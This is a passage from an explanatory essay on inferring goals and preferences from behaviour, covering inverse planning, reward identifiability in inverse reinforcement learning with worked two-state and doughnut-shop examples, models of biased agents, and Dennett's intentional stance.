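In another scenario the word was *chump*, and the researchers chose moves that made *jump* and *hump* look likely. Most people didn't think of *chump* until the last move. Neither of the proposal-based models did much better with two samples. Exact inference, which included *chump* among the candidates from the start, gave it a substantial probability two moves earlier.

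*Chump* is a rare word, so exact inference gave it a low prior probability too, but evidence can overcome a low prior. If the observer never considers a word, no evidence can raise its probability. Suppose the model has a 1% chance of proposing *chump* each time it draws a word. With two draws after each of 12 moves, the chance that it never considers *chump* is 0.99^24, or about 79%. With 50 draws per move, the chance falls to 0.2%, but the model then has many more plans to simulate.

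Csibra and Jacob objected that an observer must already have a goal in mind before she can predict anything from it. In line with this objection, the Block Words model first generates candidate goals from the bottom up, using what the agent has built so far, and then uses top-down prediction to eliminate the ones that don't fit. This works well here partly because a half-built word is a strong clue to the finished one, whereas a scalpel in a man's hand is a weaker clue to why he is holding it.

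Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think the approach can extend to ordinary life, because people know which steps tend to go together. If a friend boils a kettle, for example, an observer will quickly think of tea. The researchers suggest taking this knowledge from large language models, which learn such patterns from text, and using it to build faster programs that each propose goals in a particular setting.

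A language model could suggest goals that nobody had listed, but the observer would still have to simulate a plan for each one. To calculate the weights, she would also need to know how likely the model was to propose each goal. Language models assign probabilities to the text they produce, but "make tea" and "have a cup of tea" describe the same goal, so she would have to add up the probabilities of every phrasing. A goal that people rarely write about might also come up as seldom as *chump*.

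## A two-state world in which different rewards produce the same behaviour

In the mazes and the block game, each candidate goal was a single place or word. In inverse reinforcement learning, the candidates are reward functions, which can give a number to every situation the agent might be in. For example, a reward function might give a high number to reaching the office, a low one to passing the bakery and a negative one to getting wet. An observer no longer has to think of the right goal, but far more candidates will fit the same behaviour.

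### The inverse problem stated exactly

Researchers usually describe the agent's situation as a Markov decision process. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, define it by six things:

- the states the agent can be in
- the actions it can take
- the dynamics, meaning the probability of each next state, given the current state and action
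- the probability of starting in each state
- the reward function, which gives a number for each step
- the discount, a number between 0 and 1 that reduces the value of later rewards

With a discount of 0.9, a reward of 1 is worth 0.9 if it comes one step later and about 0.35 if it comes ten steps later. The optimal policy has the highest expected total of discounted rewards from every state. The forward problem is to work out this policy from the reward function.

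Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell stated the inverse problem in 2000. The observer knows the agent's policy, assumes that it is optimal, and knows everything about the situation except the reward function, which she has to find. They also proved a theorem about which reward functions fit. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, write it like this, for rewards that depend only on the state:

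(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)^(−1) R ≥ 0, for every action a

R lists the reward of each state, and γ is the discount factor. P_π and P_a are tables of where the agent goes next under its policy and under action a, and I is the identity matrix. The expression (I − γP_π)^(−1) R gives the total discounted reward from each state if the agent follows its policy. The formula compares where the policy leads with where action a would lead. A policy is optimal exactly when no other action does better in any state.

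If R is zero everywhere, the left side is zero and the condition holds for any policy. An agent that cares about nothing has no reason to prefer one action over another, so it might do whatever the observer saw. Further observation can't rule out a zero reward, because every policy is optimal under it in every environment.

### Two rewards and one policy

Suppose a world has two states, and at each step the agent can either stay or switch to the other state. The discount factor is 0.9. Under reward function R, the agent gets 1 for each step that ends in state 2 and 0 for each step that ends in state 1. The optimal policy is to switch to state 2 and stay there. From there the agent collects 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 and so on, which adds up to 10.

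Reward shaping turns R into a different reward function with the same optimal policy. It attaches a number called a potential to each state, and changes the reward for every step:

new reward = old reward + discount × potential of the next state − potential of the current state

If state 1 has a potential of 5 and state 2 has a potential of 0, the reward for switching from state 1 becomes 1 + 0.9 × 0 − 5 = −4, and the reward for staying in state 1 becomes 0 + 0.9 × 5 − 5 = −0.5. The new reward function is R′ in the table. Each total in the table is the reward for the move plus 0.9 times the best total available from the next state.

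| Move | Reward under R | Reward under R′ | Total under R | Total under R′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switch from 1 | 1 | −4 | 10 | 5 |
| Stay in 1 | 0 | −0.5 | 9 | 4 |
| Stay in 2 | 1 | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| Switch from 2 | 0 | 4.5 | 9 | 9 |

Under both reward functions, the agent does best to switch from state 1 and stay in state 2, and the better move is worth exactly 1 more than the other in each case.

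Ng and colleagues proved in 1999 that shaping never changes the optimal policy, whatever the potentials. The reason is that the added terms cancel. Write Φ for the potential, and suppose the agent passes through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on. Shaping adds

[0.9Φ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + 0.9 × [0.9Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … = −Φ(s₀)

Every potential except the first is added once and subtracted once, so these cancel out. An agent that starts in state 1 therefore gets 5 less in total whatever it does, so it has no reason to change its behaviour.

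R and R′ nevertheless describe different motives. Under R, the agent likes being in state 2. R′ is like a credit card offer, where state 1 means having the card. The customer gets 4.5 for signing up, pays 0.5 a month to keep the card, and pays 4 to cancel it. A patient customer turns the offer down, or cancels if he already has the card. An observer who sees a customer cancel a card and never get another can't tell whether the customer dislikes cards or has added up the charges.

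### What an impatient agent would do

If the discount is 0, the agent cares only about its next reward. Under R it behaves as before. Under R′ it stays in state 1, because staying gives −0.5 and leaving gives −4, and it leaves state 2, because leaving gives 4.5 and staying gives 1.

The agent's behaviour can also reverse at discounts above 0. The potentials in R′ cancel exactly only if the agent's discount is 0.9. If the discount is g instead, R′ has the same effect as R with an extra reward of (0.9 − g) × 5 for arriving in state 1. The behaviour reverses when g is below 0.7, because the extra reward then exceeds the 1 the agent gets for arriving in state 2. With a potential of 500 instead of 5, it would reverse at any discount below 0.898.

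### Differences in units and differences in motive

Amin and Singh separate two kinds of ambiguity. The first, which they call "representational", arises when two reward functions lead to the same optimal policies in every environment with the same states. Such functions express the same incentives in different units. For rewards that depend only on the state, this happens when one reward function is the other multiplied by a positive number, plus a constant. For example, rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 for four states are equivalent to 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. Amin and Singh therefore rescale every reward function so that the worst state gets 0 and the best gets 1. They also don't require a method to recognise an agent with the same reward in every state, since such an agent could behave exactly like one that prefers some states to others.

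The other, more serious kind, which they call "experimental", occurs when several reward functions fit the observed behaviour but would lead to different behaviour in some other environment. R and R′ are an example, because they lead to different behaviour when the discount changes.

However, Amin and Singh's assumption that rewards depend only on the state would exclude R′. Under R′, the agent receives 4.5 for moving to state 1 from state 2, but −0.5 for staying in state 1. If the reward for being in a state must be the same wherever the agent came from, Ng and Russell's condition requires only that the reward for state 2 be at least as high as the reward for state 1. Unless the two rewards are equal, every solution is then R in different units. So how ambiguous the behaviour is depends partly on which reward functions the observer considers.

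### Learning more by changing the environment

Amin and Singh show how an observer could remove the experimental ambiguity if she could change everything about the environment except its states. She first pairs the states and lets the agent stay in one or move to the other. Each round halves the number of candidates for the best state, and she finds the worst state the same way.

In each remaining state, she then lets the agent choose between staying there for good and taking a gamble that leads permanently to either the best state or the worst. If it refuses a gamble with a 50% chance of the best state but accepts one with a 75% chance, the state's reward is between 0.5 and 0.75 on a scale from 0 (worst) to 1 (best). Each further gamble halves the range, so ten gambles are enough to find the reward to within about a thousandth. She can test all the states at once, so the number of experiments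 grows only with the logarithm of the number of states.

Real experimenters have less power over the environment. Amin and Singh also simulated an experimenter who could only build walls in a grid of 100 squares, like the barrier between the two goals in the earlier maze. One square was worth 10, five were worth 1 and the rest nothing. They tried to infer these rewards from behaviour in a single maze, and repeated this for 100 random mazes and several settings of a standard method. Even the best combination of maze and settings misjudged some square by more than 5. They then chose each new maze to rule out as many of the remaining reward functions as possible, and report that this was effective.

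These experiments also require the observer to know the agent's discount. In one of Amin and Singh's examples, an agent prefers square y to square x when y is 4 steps away and x is 11 steps away. If its discount is 0.9, y must be worth at least 48% as much as x. If its discount is 0.8, y might be worth only 21% as much.

### Learning over a series of tasks

In *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017) consider a machine that acts on a person's behalf in one task after another. The machine knows the part of the person's reward that changes with the task, but has to learn the part that stays the same. If the task is to park a car in a space, for example, the person also cares about not boxing in the neighbours.

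The known part of the reward gives the machine a scale for measuring the unknown part. In the two-state world, an observer could add a known bonus for every arrival in state 1. With a bonus of 0.5 the agent still prefers state 2, and with 1.5 it prefers state 1. By trying bonuses between these values, the observer would find that state 2 is worth 1 more than state 1. Without a bonus, the observer could learn only that state 2 is better. If the machine can choose its tasks, it can use this method to find the person's rewards to any accuracy, up to a constant.

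If the machine can't choose its tasks, it may get the same one for ever and never learn the rest of the person's rewards. Amin and colleagues give a method that still limits the total number of mistakes it makes, even if someone picks the tasks to cause mistakes. The machine keeps a region of reward functions that might be right and acts on the one at the centre. When it does noticeably worse than the person would have done, the person demonstrates the right behaviour, which rules out the reward functions on one side of the centre. If the machine has ten numbers to learn, each mistake shrinks the region by at least 4.4%, and this limits the total. But a mistake can still come late, so the machine may get an unfamiliar task wrong after years of familiar ones without a mistake.

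### Comparing patient and impatient agents

*Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) studies agents that value some randomness in their behaviour as well as their rewards. They don't always take the best action, but like the Boltzmann-rational agents in the maze, they take better actions more often. With the weight on randomness set to 1, an agent in the two-state world makes the better move 73.1% of the time under both R and R′.

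The randomness helps the observer to some extent. An agent with zero rewards would choose each move half the time, so a figure of 73.1% rules that out. But it doesn't separate R from R′. Cao and colleagues prove that the observer can give each state any value v she likes, meaning the total the agent can expect from there, and exactly one reward function will then fit the behaviour:

reward = λ log(probability of the action) + v(current state) − discount × expected v(next state)

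Here λ is the weight on randomness. The two-state world has four rewards, one for each move. The observer learns only two independent probabilities, one for each state, which leaves two numbers free. One is a constant added to all the rewards, which is harmless. The other is the difference in potential that separates R from R′.

She can find the missing number by watching a second agent with the same rewards but a different discount. The table shows how often an agent would choose state 2 next.

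| Discount | Under R | Under R′ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 73.1% | 73.1% |
| 0.89 | 73.1% | 72.1% |
| 0 | 73.1% | 2.9% |

If an agent with a discount of 0 chooses state 2 once, the odds in favour of R rise by a factor of 25. Cao and colleagues prove that two sufficiently different discounts, or two sufficiently different sets of dynamics, usually determine the rewards up to a constant. They warn that small errors in the data can matter a lot when the two situations are similar. With discounts of 0.9 and 0.89, the observer would need to see about 8,000 choices for the difference between R and R′ to reach two standard errors.

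Two agents with the same rewards and different discounts may be hard to find, and harder to recognise. An observer can use a deadline instead. With one move left, an agent has no future to consider, so it behaves as if its discount were 0. Cao and colleagues, extending a result by Kim and colleagues, show that an observer can find the rewards up to a constant by watching how the behaviour changes as the deadline approaches. In the two-state world, watching an agent with two moves would be enough. This works only if the rewards don't change over time and the observer knows what each final state is worth to the agent. Without knowing the final values, the observer might not be able to tell whether a customer who cancels his card in the last month dislikes cards or expects a charge afterwards.

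Changing the dynamics is less reliable, because the result depends on which variables determine the reward. Cao and colleagues let the reward depend on the state and the action. Skalse and Abate also let it depend on the next state, and shaping then preserves the optimal policy under any dynamics, as long as the discount stays the same. If switching failed half the time and the agent's reward depended on where it actually ended up, R and R′ would still produce the same behaviour.

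### How methods choose among the rewards that fit

A method that must return one reward function needs a rule for choosing among those that fit. Ng and Russell suggested preferring rewards that make the observed actions better than the alternatives by the widest margin, with a penalty for large rewards. Suppose each of the two states has a single reward between −1 and 1. For the same observed behaviour, the rule gives −1 to state 1 and 1 to state 2 if the weight of the penalty is less than 2. If the weight is more than 2, the rule gives 0 to both, which implies that the agent wants nothing.

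Maximum-entropy methods find the most random behaviour that matches certain statistics of the demonstrations. This is a cautious way to forecast behaviour, because it adds as little structure as possible to what the observer has seen. But if two reward functions predict the same behaviour, the randomness of that behaviour is no reason to prefer one to the other. Cao and colleagues point out that a common version of the method in effect assumes that every state has the same future value, as if the agent were myopic. In the two-state world, this version would return R, up to a constant, even if the agent's real reward function was R′.

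With a Bayesian method, the choice between R and R′ depends on their prior probabilities. Suppose the observer's prior for each of the four rewards is a bell curve centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 1. The rewards in R′ are much larger than those in R, so she favours R by about 51 million to 1. With a standard deviation of 10, she favours R by only 1.2 to 1. Observing more behaviour at a discount of 0.9 will not change either figure. If R and R′ are the only candidates, she will expect an agent with a discount of 0 to choose state 2 about 73% of the time under the first prior and 41% under the second.

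Unlike a method that returns only R, a Bayesian method can show that R and R′ are both still possible. It also makes the preference between them explicit as a prior probability, which other people can dispute.

Such a preference can be reasonable, since R is simpler than R′ and perhaps most agents have simple rewards. Skalse and Abate explain that if the true reward function is probably simple, a method that prefers simple ones will probably give an answer close to the truth. This requires that the simple reward functions that fit the behaviour don't differ in ways that matter. But the evidence that agents have simple rewards has to come from something other than this agent's behaviour, such as other agents whose rewards the observer already knows.

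### When the ambiguity matters

By Skalse and Abate's test, the ambiguity is harmless for a given purpose if any two reward functions that produce the same behaviour also give the same result for that purpose. In the two-state world, either R or R′ will do if the goal is only to make a machine imitate the agent, but explaining why the agent prefers state 2 requires knowing which is right.

For agents that choose randomly in the ways described above, Skalse and Abate prove that all the reward functions that fit the agent's behaviour rank every policy in the same order, as long as the environment stays the same. An observer can therefore use any of them to find the best policy or to compare two suboptimal ones.

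A perfectly optimal agent reveals less about its preferences than one that occasionally makes mistakes. If a man always orders the fish, an observer can order for him as long as there is fish, but she can't tell whether he prefers the steak to the salad. If he sometimes ordered the other dishes, and the steak more often than the salad, she could infer that he prefers the steak, provided she is right about how he makes mistakes.

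The guarantee no longer holds when the environment changes. Suppose switching in the two-state world never fails, and a third reward function adds to R a penalty of 1,000 for each failed switch. It produces the same behaviour as R because the penalty never applies. If one switch in ten then starts failing, each attempt to leave state 1 incurs an average penalty of 100, while being in state 2 is worth only 10. An agent with the third reward function would stay in state 1, while an agent with R would keep trying to leave. With a large enough penalty, the two agents would behave differently even if failures were extremely rare.

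Skalse and Abate prove that this problem is general. They measure the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0 to 1. The distance is 0 when both functions rank all policies in the same order, and pairs that rank them in opposite orders are among those at distance 1. After any change in the dynamics, however small, some reward functions that fitted the old behaviour equally well will be at distance 1 in the new environment. The same is true after any change in the discount, in any world where actions make a difference.

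These theorems describe the worst case, so they don't imply that an inferred reward function will usually fail in a new environment. R and R′ remain interchangeable at any discount between 0.7 and 1, so an observer who chose the wrong one could still predict correctly after a moderate change in the discount. But she couldn't have learned how low the discount could go from the behaviour at 0.9, which would have been the same if the potential had been 500 and the lower limit 0.898.

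## A walker who stops at a doughnut shop and whether it was a mistake

In the two-state world, several reward functions fitted the same behaviour even though the observer knew how the agent turned rewards into actions. Observers seldom know this about people, who forget things, misjudge distances and give in to temptation.

*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) describes a walker called Alice who is looking for somewhere to eat. She takes the shortest route towards a vegetarian café but goes into a doughnut shop on the way. She may prefer doughnuts, or she may prefer the café and have given in to a temptation she would have wanted to resist when she set out.

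Another branch of the doughnut shop was closer to the walker's starting point. If she had wanted a doughnut from the beginning, she would probably have gone there, which counts against a simple preference for doughnuts.

### How a preference can reverse on the way

The agents in the two-state world discounted later rewards by the same proportion for every step of delay, so they never changed their minds about which of two future rewards was better. Evans and colleagues instead use hyperbolic discounting, a standard explanation of temptation and procrastination. A reward d steps away keeps 1/(1 + kd) of its value, where k sets how impatient the agent is. With k at 1 and steps of one day, $110 in 31 days is worth 3.44 and $100 in 30 days is worth 3.23, so the agent plans to wait for the $110. Thirty days later, the $100 is available immediately and worth 100, while the $110 is still a day away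 and worth 55, so the agent takes the $100.

Suppose Alice values a doughnut at 10 and a meal at the café at 24, and k is 1. At the start, the nearer branch is four steps away and the café eight. The doughnut is worth 10/5, or 2, and the café 24/9, or 2.67, so she heads for the café. Four steps later, the branch on her route is one step away and the café four. Now the doughnut is worth 10/2, or 5, and the café 24/5, or 4.8, so she stops for the doughnut. She would have gone straight to the nearer branch if she had valued the café at less than 18, and walked past the doughnuts if she had valued it at more than 25.

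Evans and colleagues call Alice naive because she doesn't foresee that her preference will change. Beth, a sophisticated walker with similar tastes, foresees the change in her own preference and takes a longer route to the café to avoid the doughnut shop.

Their model treats five things as unknown: what the walker values, which shops she believes are open, how strongly she discounts future rewards, whether she is naive or sophisticated, and how randomly she acts. It scores combinations of these in the same way that the maze models score goals, and every combination within fixed limits has the same prior probability. If Alice knows which shops are open and the two branches are equally good, the model implies that she is either naive or acting very randomly. Without those assumptions, it is also possible that she did not know the nearer branch was open, or that she likes the other branch better.

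Evans and colleagues then tested whether people reason in the same way. People saw a lapse mainly when they had separate evidence of what the walker wanted. In one experiment, 120 people knew that the walker had accurate information and had already seen evidence that she liked the café. They rated giving in to temptation as the best explanation of Alice's walk, and avoiding temptation as the best explanation of Beth's. In another, 71 people saw one of the walks without this background and wrote their own explanations, which mentioned false beliefs and simple preferences more often than temptation. The model also ranked temptation lower here, because temptation explains the walk only if the café's value falls within a narrow range, like the 18 to 25 above.

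In the last experiment, 50 people saw a walker choose doughnuts twice and the café once. The model gave a probability of 0.59 that she preferred the café, and 54% of people agreed. The margin of error was 7 points, so people may have been evenly split. But a version of the model that left out temptation inferred that she preferred doughnuts, and people didn't clearly favour that answer either. As with the maze films, the experiments compare the model only with human judgment.

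### Four ways to choose doughnuts

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) generalises the problem. A planner, which includes all the agent's biases and errors, turns a reward function into a policy. The observer sees only the policy.

Imagine someone who chooses between doughnuts and the café many times and picks doughnuts 88.1% of the time. If she is Boltzmann-rational, the probability that she picks doughnuts is

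P(doughnuts) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β × (value of doughnuts − value of café)))

This depends only on β multiplied by the difference in value, so very different people can make the same choices.

| Chooser | β | Value of doughnuts | Value of café | P(doughnuts) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0.881 |
| Decisive | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0.881 |
| Perverse | −1 | −2 | 0 | 0.881 |
| Habitual | none | anything | anything | 0.881 |

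The steady chooser likes doughnuts. The decisive chooser likes them half as much but acts on her preferences more reliably. The perverse chooser dislikes doughnuts and tends to choose what she dislikes. The habitual chooser would pick doughnuts 88.1% of the time whatever she valued, so she isn't Boltzmann-rational.

Adding a salad to the menu wouldn't distinguish between the first three. Whatever value the salad has for the steady chooser, the decisive chooser would make the same choices if the salad had half that value for it, and the perverse chooser would do so if the salad had the negative of that value.

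Armstrong and Mindermann prove a "no free lunch" theorem, which states that for any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function. The proof uses a planner like the habitual chooser, which ignores the reward function and always produces the observed policy. More data can't help, because the theorem assumes the observer already knows exactly what the agent would do in every situation. The theorem also places no restrictions on the planner, and Armstrong and Mindermann admit that this makes the result unsurprising.

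Suppose a machine is designed to help the agent but can observe only her behaviour. Its shortfall is the gap between how well it does and the best it could have done. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a result by Everitt and colleagues about corrupted rewards to show that, whatever the machine does, some reward function that fits her behaviour makes this shortfall at least half as large as the worst possible.

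### Why simplicity doesn't settle it

Scientists usually deal with such problems by preferring simple explanations, and the perverse and habitual choosers do look contrived. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a planner and reward function together by the length of the shortest computer program that produces both. They find three absurd pairs that are among the simplest:

- The agent wants nothing, and her planner just produces the observed behaviour.
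- The agent gets a reward of 1 for whatever she in fact does and 0 for anything else, and always takes the action with the highest immediate reward.
- The agent gets −1 for whatever she in fact does and 0 for anything else, and always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward.

On the second account Alice never makes a mistake, and on the third she never does anything else.

These absurd pairs are simple because each adds only a few lines to a program for the policy. No pair that fits the behaviour can be much shorter than that program, since running the pair's planner on its reward function produces the policy. Similarly, adding a few symbols to a realistic account of Alice reverses both the planner and the reward function. This gives an almost equally simple account in which she wants the opposite of everything she really wants.

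The proofs cover agents with deterministic policies, and require a programming language in which these operations are short. They also treat two programs as equally complex if their lengths differ by less than some constant. Such differences can matter, because a common simplicity rule halves the prior probability for every extra bit, so a ten-bit difference would favour the shorter account by 1,024 to 1. But which account is shorter might depend on whether the language has a shorter word for "maximise" or "minimise", which is not evidence about Alice.

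Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture, but don't prove, that a realistic account is more complex than the absurd ones. A realistic account has to give the size of every bias and explain, for instance, why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. It also has to settle what counts as rational, which people disagree about between and within cultures and sometimes change their minds about. These are good reasons to expect a long program. If the conjecture is false, simplicity may rule out the absurd pairs, but the realistic account and its reversal would still be about equally simple.

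### Adding assumptions about people

An observer who assumes that β is positive can rule out the perverse chooser, and one who assumes that β is 1 will conclude that doughnuts are worth 2 more than the café. Armstrong and Mindermann call these "normative assumptions", and think people must share many of them, since people often agree about one another's motives. Biology may support a positive β if the walker wants to eat, because she would soon starve if she kept choosing what she disliked. We can very safely assume that she wants to eat, but this is an assumption about her reward function, and the observer didn't get it from her choices alone.

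Suppose the observer offers the walker a bonus for choosing the café and can safely assume that it is worth 1 to her. The steady chooser now picks doughnuts 73.1% of the time, the decisive chooser 50%, the perverse chooser 95.3%, and the habitual chooser still 88.1%. With enough choices, the observer can tell all four apart. But if the bonus is worth −1 to the perverse chooser, she picks doughnuts 73.1% of the time, just like the steady one, and the observer can't tell them apart without knowing what the bonus is worth to her.

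Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tried to learn the planner from behaviour in many mazes. They simulated 12 kinds of agent, including naive, sophisticated, short-sighted and overconfident ones, and trained a neural network to imitate the agents' planning. Their methods assume that an agent plans the same way in similar mazes. They point out that this assumption alone isn't enough, because an agent who maximises a reward behaves exactly like one who minimises its negative. They therefore either gave the observer the rewards for some mazes or assumed that the agent was close to optimal.

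The table shows how much of the available reward a machine would collect by acting on the inferred reward function, and how often each method predicted an optimal agent's moves after the walls changed.

| What the method assumes | Reward collected, average over all agents | Moves predicted, optimal agent |
|---|---|---|
| Agent is optimal | 67.0% | 61.3% |
| Agent is Boltzmann-rational | 79.7% | 59.8% |
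| Same planner, some rewards known | 89.5% | 62.0% |
| Same planner, close to optimal | 86.4% | 63.6% |
| Same planner only | 2.6% | 72.4% |

The method with the fewest assumptions predicted behaviour best but recovered almost no information about the rewards. It also predicted best for naive, sophisticated, short-sighted and overconfident agents. An observer who judged the methods by their predictions, even in new mazes, would have chosen the one whose inferred goals were nearly useless.

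Shah and colleagues are pessimistic about learning planners this way, because the neural network planned imprecisely. An exact planner collected 98.1% of the reward when the agents were optimal, but it averaged only 71.9% over all 12 kinds of agent because it did very badly with some that acted randomly. Learning the planner can therefore still help when the observer doesn't know what kind of agent he is watching.

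### Modelling particular mistakes

An observer can list the mistakes people tend to make instead of learning the planner from scratch. *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents* (2021) extends sequential inverse plan search, which simulates agents who plan only a few steps ahead. The extended model also allows for agents who briefly confuse their goal with a similar one or do something they didn't intend. In one test, an agent stacks blocks to spell *paer* and then corrects it to *pear*. Human observers and the extended model inferred *pear* as soon as all four letters were in the tower. A Boltzmann-rational model favoured *reap* because it takes fewer moves to reach from *paer*.

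Over 16 scenarios in each of two games, the full model matched people's judgments better than the simpler ones, though it did slightly worse than some of them when the only mistakes were slips of action. In both games the observer also had a short list of goals and a list of likely errors. If *paer* had been on the list of goals, the misspelling could have been the agent's goal.

An agent's mistakes can even make its goals easier to infer. In an example from *Human irrationality* (2021), a rational walker avoids a hole whatever rewards are nearby, so an observer learns nothing about those rewards. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the larger reward. Only an observer who knows that the walker is an optimist can infer from this which reward is larger.

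Some mistakes disappear with time. Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, study people who choose badly at first and then improve. They give guarantees for some methods of inferring what such people want, and show that in other cases no guarantee is possible. A lasting bias is harder to deal with. *From Observation to Intervention* (2026) considers a user who learns honestly from experiences that her bias has distorted. An observer can't separate the bias from her preferences, however long he watches. If the bias depends on what she already believes, as confirmation bias does, he can separate them by intervening with a series of unrewarded trials.

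Armstrong and Mindermann also suggest looking at how an agent reaches a decision. They imagine a poker player with a strong hand who calls a bet. She may want the money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter her opponent and have judged from his confidence that she will probably lose. If she were a computer program, an observer could read the code and see which calculation led to the call. But the observer would still have to know that a variable labelled "chance of winning" stood for that, and the variables in a human brain have no labels.

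### When the assumed planner is slightly wrong

No list of biases will be complete, so it matters how much harm a small error in the planner does. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, assume unlimited data and ask when an observer with the wrong planner will still infer a good enough reward function. They use two standards. The weaker one requires the inferred function to have the same best policies as the true one, and the stronger one requires it to rank all policies in the same order. Their main results are:

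- An observer who assumes Boltzmann-rationality meets the weaker standard if the agent sometimes takes every action and takes the best ones most often.
- He meets the stronger standard only if the agent really is Boltzmann-rational, though he can be wrong about β as long as it is positive.
- An observer who assumes perfect optimality can't afford any error about the planner.
- An observer who is wrong about the agent's discount, or about how actions change the world, can fail both standards under nearly any planner.

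An observer who assumes that β is 1 will therefore rank the decisive chooser's options correctly but will think she likes doughnuts twice as much as she does. He will get the perverse chooser's preferences backwards. He will also be wrong about Alice if she usually gives in to temptation at the doughnut shop, because she is then usually choosing the worse option.

These standards are strict because even the smallest discrepancy counts as failure. In 2022, Skalse and Abate presumed that an observer who was nearly right about the discount would infer nearly the right preferences. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), they used a graded measure of distance and found that very mild errors about the planner can lead to very large errors in the inferred reward function. In the two-state world, for example, an observer who mistook a discount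 of 0.89 for 0.9 could infer the version of the reward function with a potential of 500. A machine that used this version at the real discount would stay in state 1.

A large distance between two reward functions doesn't always mean a large loss from acting on the wrong one. Suppose a Boltzmann-rational chooser with β at 1 values the café 0.02 more than doughnuts, and so picks it 50.5% of the time. If a slight bias lowers this to 49.5%, the observer will infer that she values doughnuts 0.02 more. The two reward functions are as far apart as possible on Skalse and Abate's scale, because they rank the options in opposite orders, but she would lose only 0.02 a meal if the wrong one were acted on.

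Hong and Bhatia (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, are more optimistic. They also show that small biases chosen to do harm can cause arbitrarily large errors. But under certain assumptions, the error in the reward function is at most proportional to the error in the planner, so better models of people lead to better inferences. Skalse and Abate object that one of these assumptions, that a single reward function fits the data best, rarely holds. They also say that two reward functions can be close by Hong and Bhatia's measure even if they rank all policies in opposite orders.

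### What prediction adds

Top-down prediction can't distinguish between the four choosers in the table. It predicts that each would pick doughnuts 88.1% of the time, so the odds between them don't change, as with the taxi and the wasp. Prediction can rule out other combinations. For example, with β at 1 and doughnuts worth only 1 more than the café, the chooser would pick doughnuts 73.1% of the time. It can also show which experiment would be informative, as it did with the bonus.

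This approach works well if the observer only wants a forecast. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) applies it to agents whose picture of the world is uncertain. The paper uses all the pictures that fit an agent's past behaviour to determine which actions the agent might take in a new situation, without trying to find the true picture.

Evans and colleagues mention someone who smokes every day but wishes she could stop. A model might predict her next cigarette perfectly and still be wrong about what she values. Similarly, the 88.1% figure is enough for a baker deciding how many doughnuts to make, but a friend choosing a route to the café with Alice needs to know whether she would rather avoid the doughnut shop.

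## A chess computer and a humanoid robot treated as having goals

A friend who wonders whether Alice really wants the doughnut assumes that there is a fact about what she wants, beyond what she can be expected to do. It is less obvious that there is such a fact about a machine. In *Intentional Systems* (1971), the philosopher Daniel Dennett considers someone playing chess against a computer. The player has never seen the computer's program and doesn't need to know whether the computer really wants anything. He can predict many of its moves by assuming that it wants to win and will choose the best move available.

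### Three ways to predict a chess computer

Dennett distinguishes three methods of prediction, which he calls stances:

- The physical stance uses the laws of nature and the physical state of the object. In principle, someone could trace the electricity through the computer until it printed a reply, but there are far too many variables. In practice, people use this stance mainly for breakdowns, as when they expect no reply because the computer isn't plugged in.
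- The design stance uses knowledge of what the parts are for, and assumes that they work. Someone who knew the program could follow its instructions to the next move. People do the same when they expect a typewriter's bell to ring near the margin.
- The intentional stance treats the object as a rational agent with beliefs and desires.

Dennett thought that the best chess computers of 1971 were already too complex for even their designers to predict from the design stance. An opponent could still use the intentional stance, in these steps:

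1. Decide what the computer is trying to achieve, such as checkmate and the capture of pieces, and how much each goal matters.
2. Take account of the constraints, which here are the rules and the position on the board.
3. Decide what information the computer has, including any false information.
4. Work out the most rational move, given all this.
5. Expect that move.

These steps make up a forward model, and inverse planning in the maze is formally related to them. In *Goal Ascription for the A-rational*, Clarke describes how Dennett reverses the process in *The Intentional Stance* (1987) to explain behaviour. The observer looks for beliefs and desires that would make the behaviour rational.

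The reverse inference, from behaviour to goals, is ambiguous. In one of Dennett's examples, a mouse sees a cat waiting at a hole on its left and cheese on its right. Dennett predicts that the mouse will go right, because it wants to eat the cheese and avoid the cat. But a frightened mouse with no appetite would also go right, and so would a hungry mouse that hadn't noticed the cat. To tell these cases apart, an observer would have to take away the cat or the cheese.

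The observer would also have to decide what to do when a prediction failed. Dennett notes that people first revise their view of what the agent knows or how much it wants each thing, and only later doubt that it is rational. If the mouse goes left, for example, they might decide that it didn't see the cat. This is often sensible, but it makes any single goal hard to rule out, because observers can usually keep the goal by changing a belief they attribute to the agent.

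Dennett accepts that beliefs and desires depend on each other in this way, but he thinks that regularities in behaviour, the needs of survival and the effects of natural selection keep the attributions from being arbitrary. On a strange planet, for example, an observer could assume that evolved creatures mostly do what helps them survive and reproduce, and work out their likely goals from the dangers and resources around them. Some of the evidence for a goal would then come from the creature's history and surroundings. The same is true of the chess computer, since its opponent knows it was built to play chess.

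People may not always reason through these steps. Clarke cites an experiment in which three-month-olds adjusted their posture within about 100 milliseconds of a caretaker starting to reach down to pick them up. By one estimate, even recognising a speech sound takes 125 to 167 milliseconds. Clarke tentatively suggests that perception identifies some simple goals without drawing on everything the observer knows. This would avoid a long search but miss relevant context. Clarke acknowledges that the infants might equally have responded to some feature of the movement without identifying a goal.

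### Whether there is a hidden goal to find

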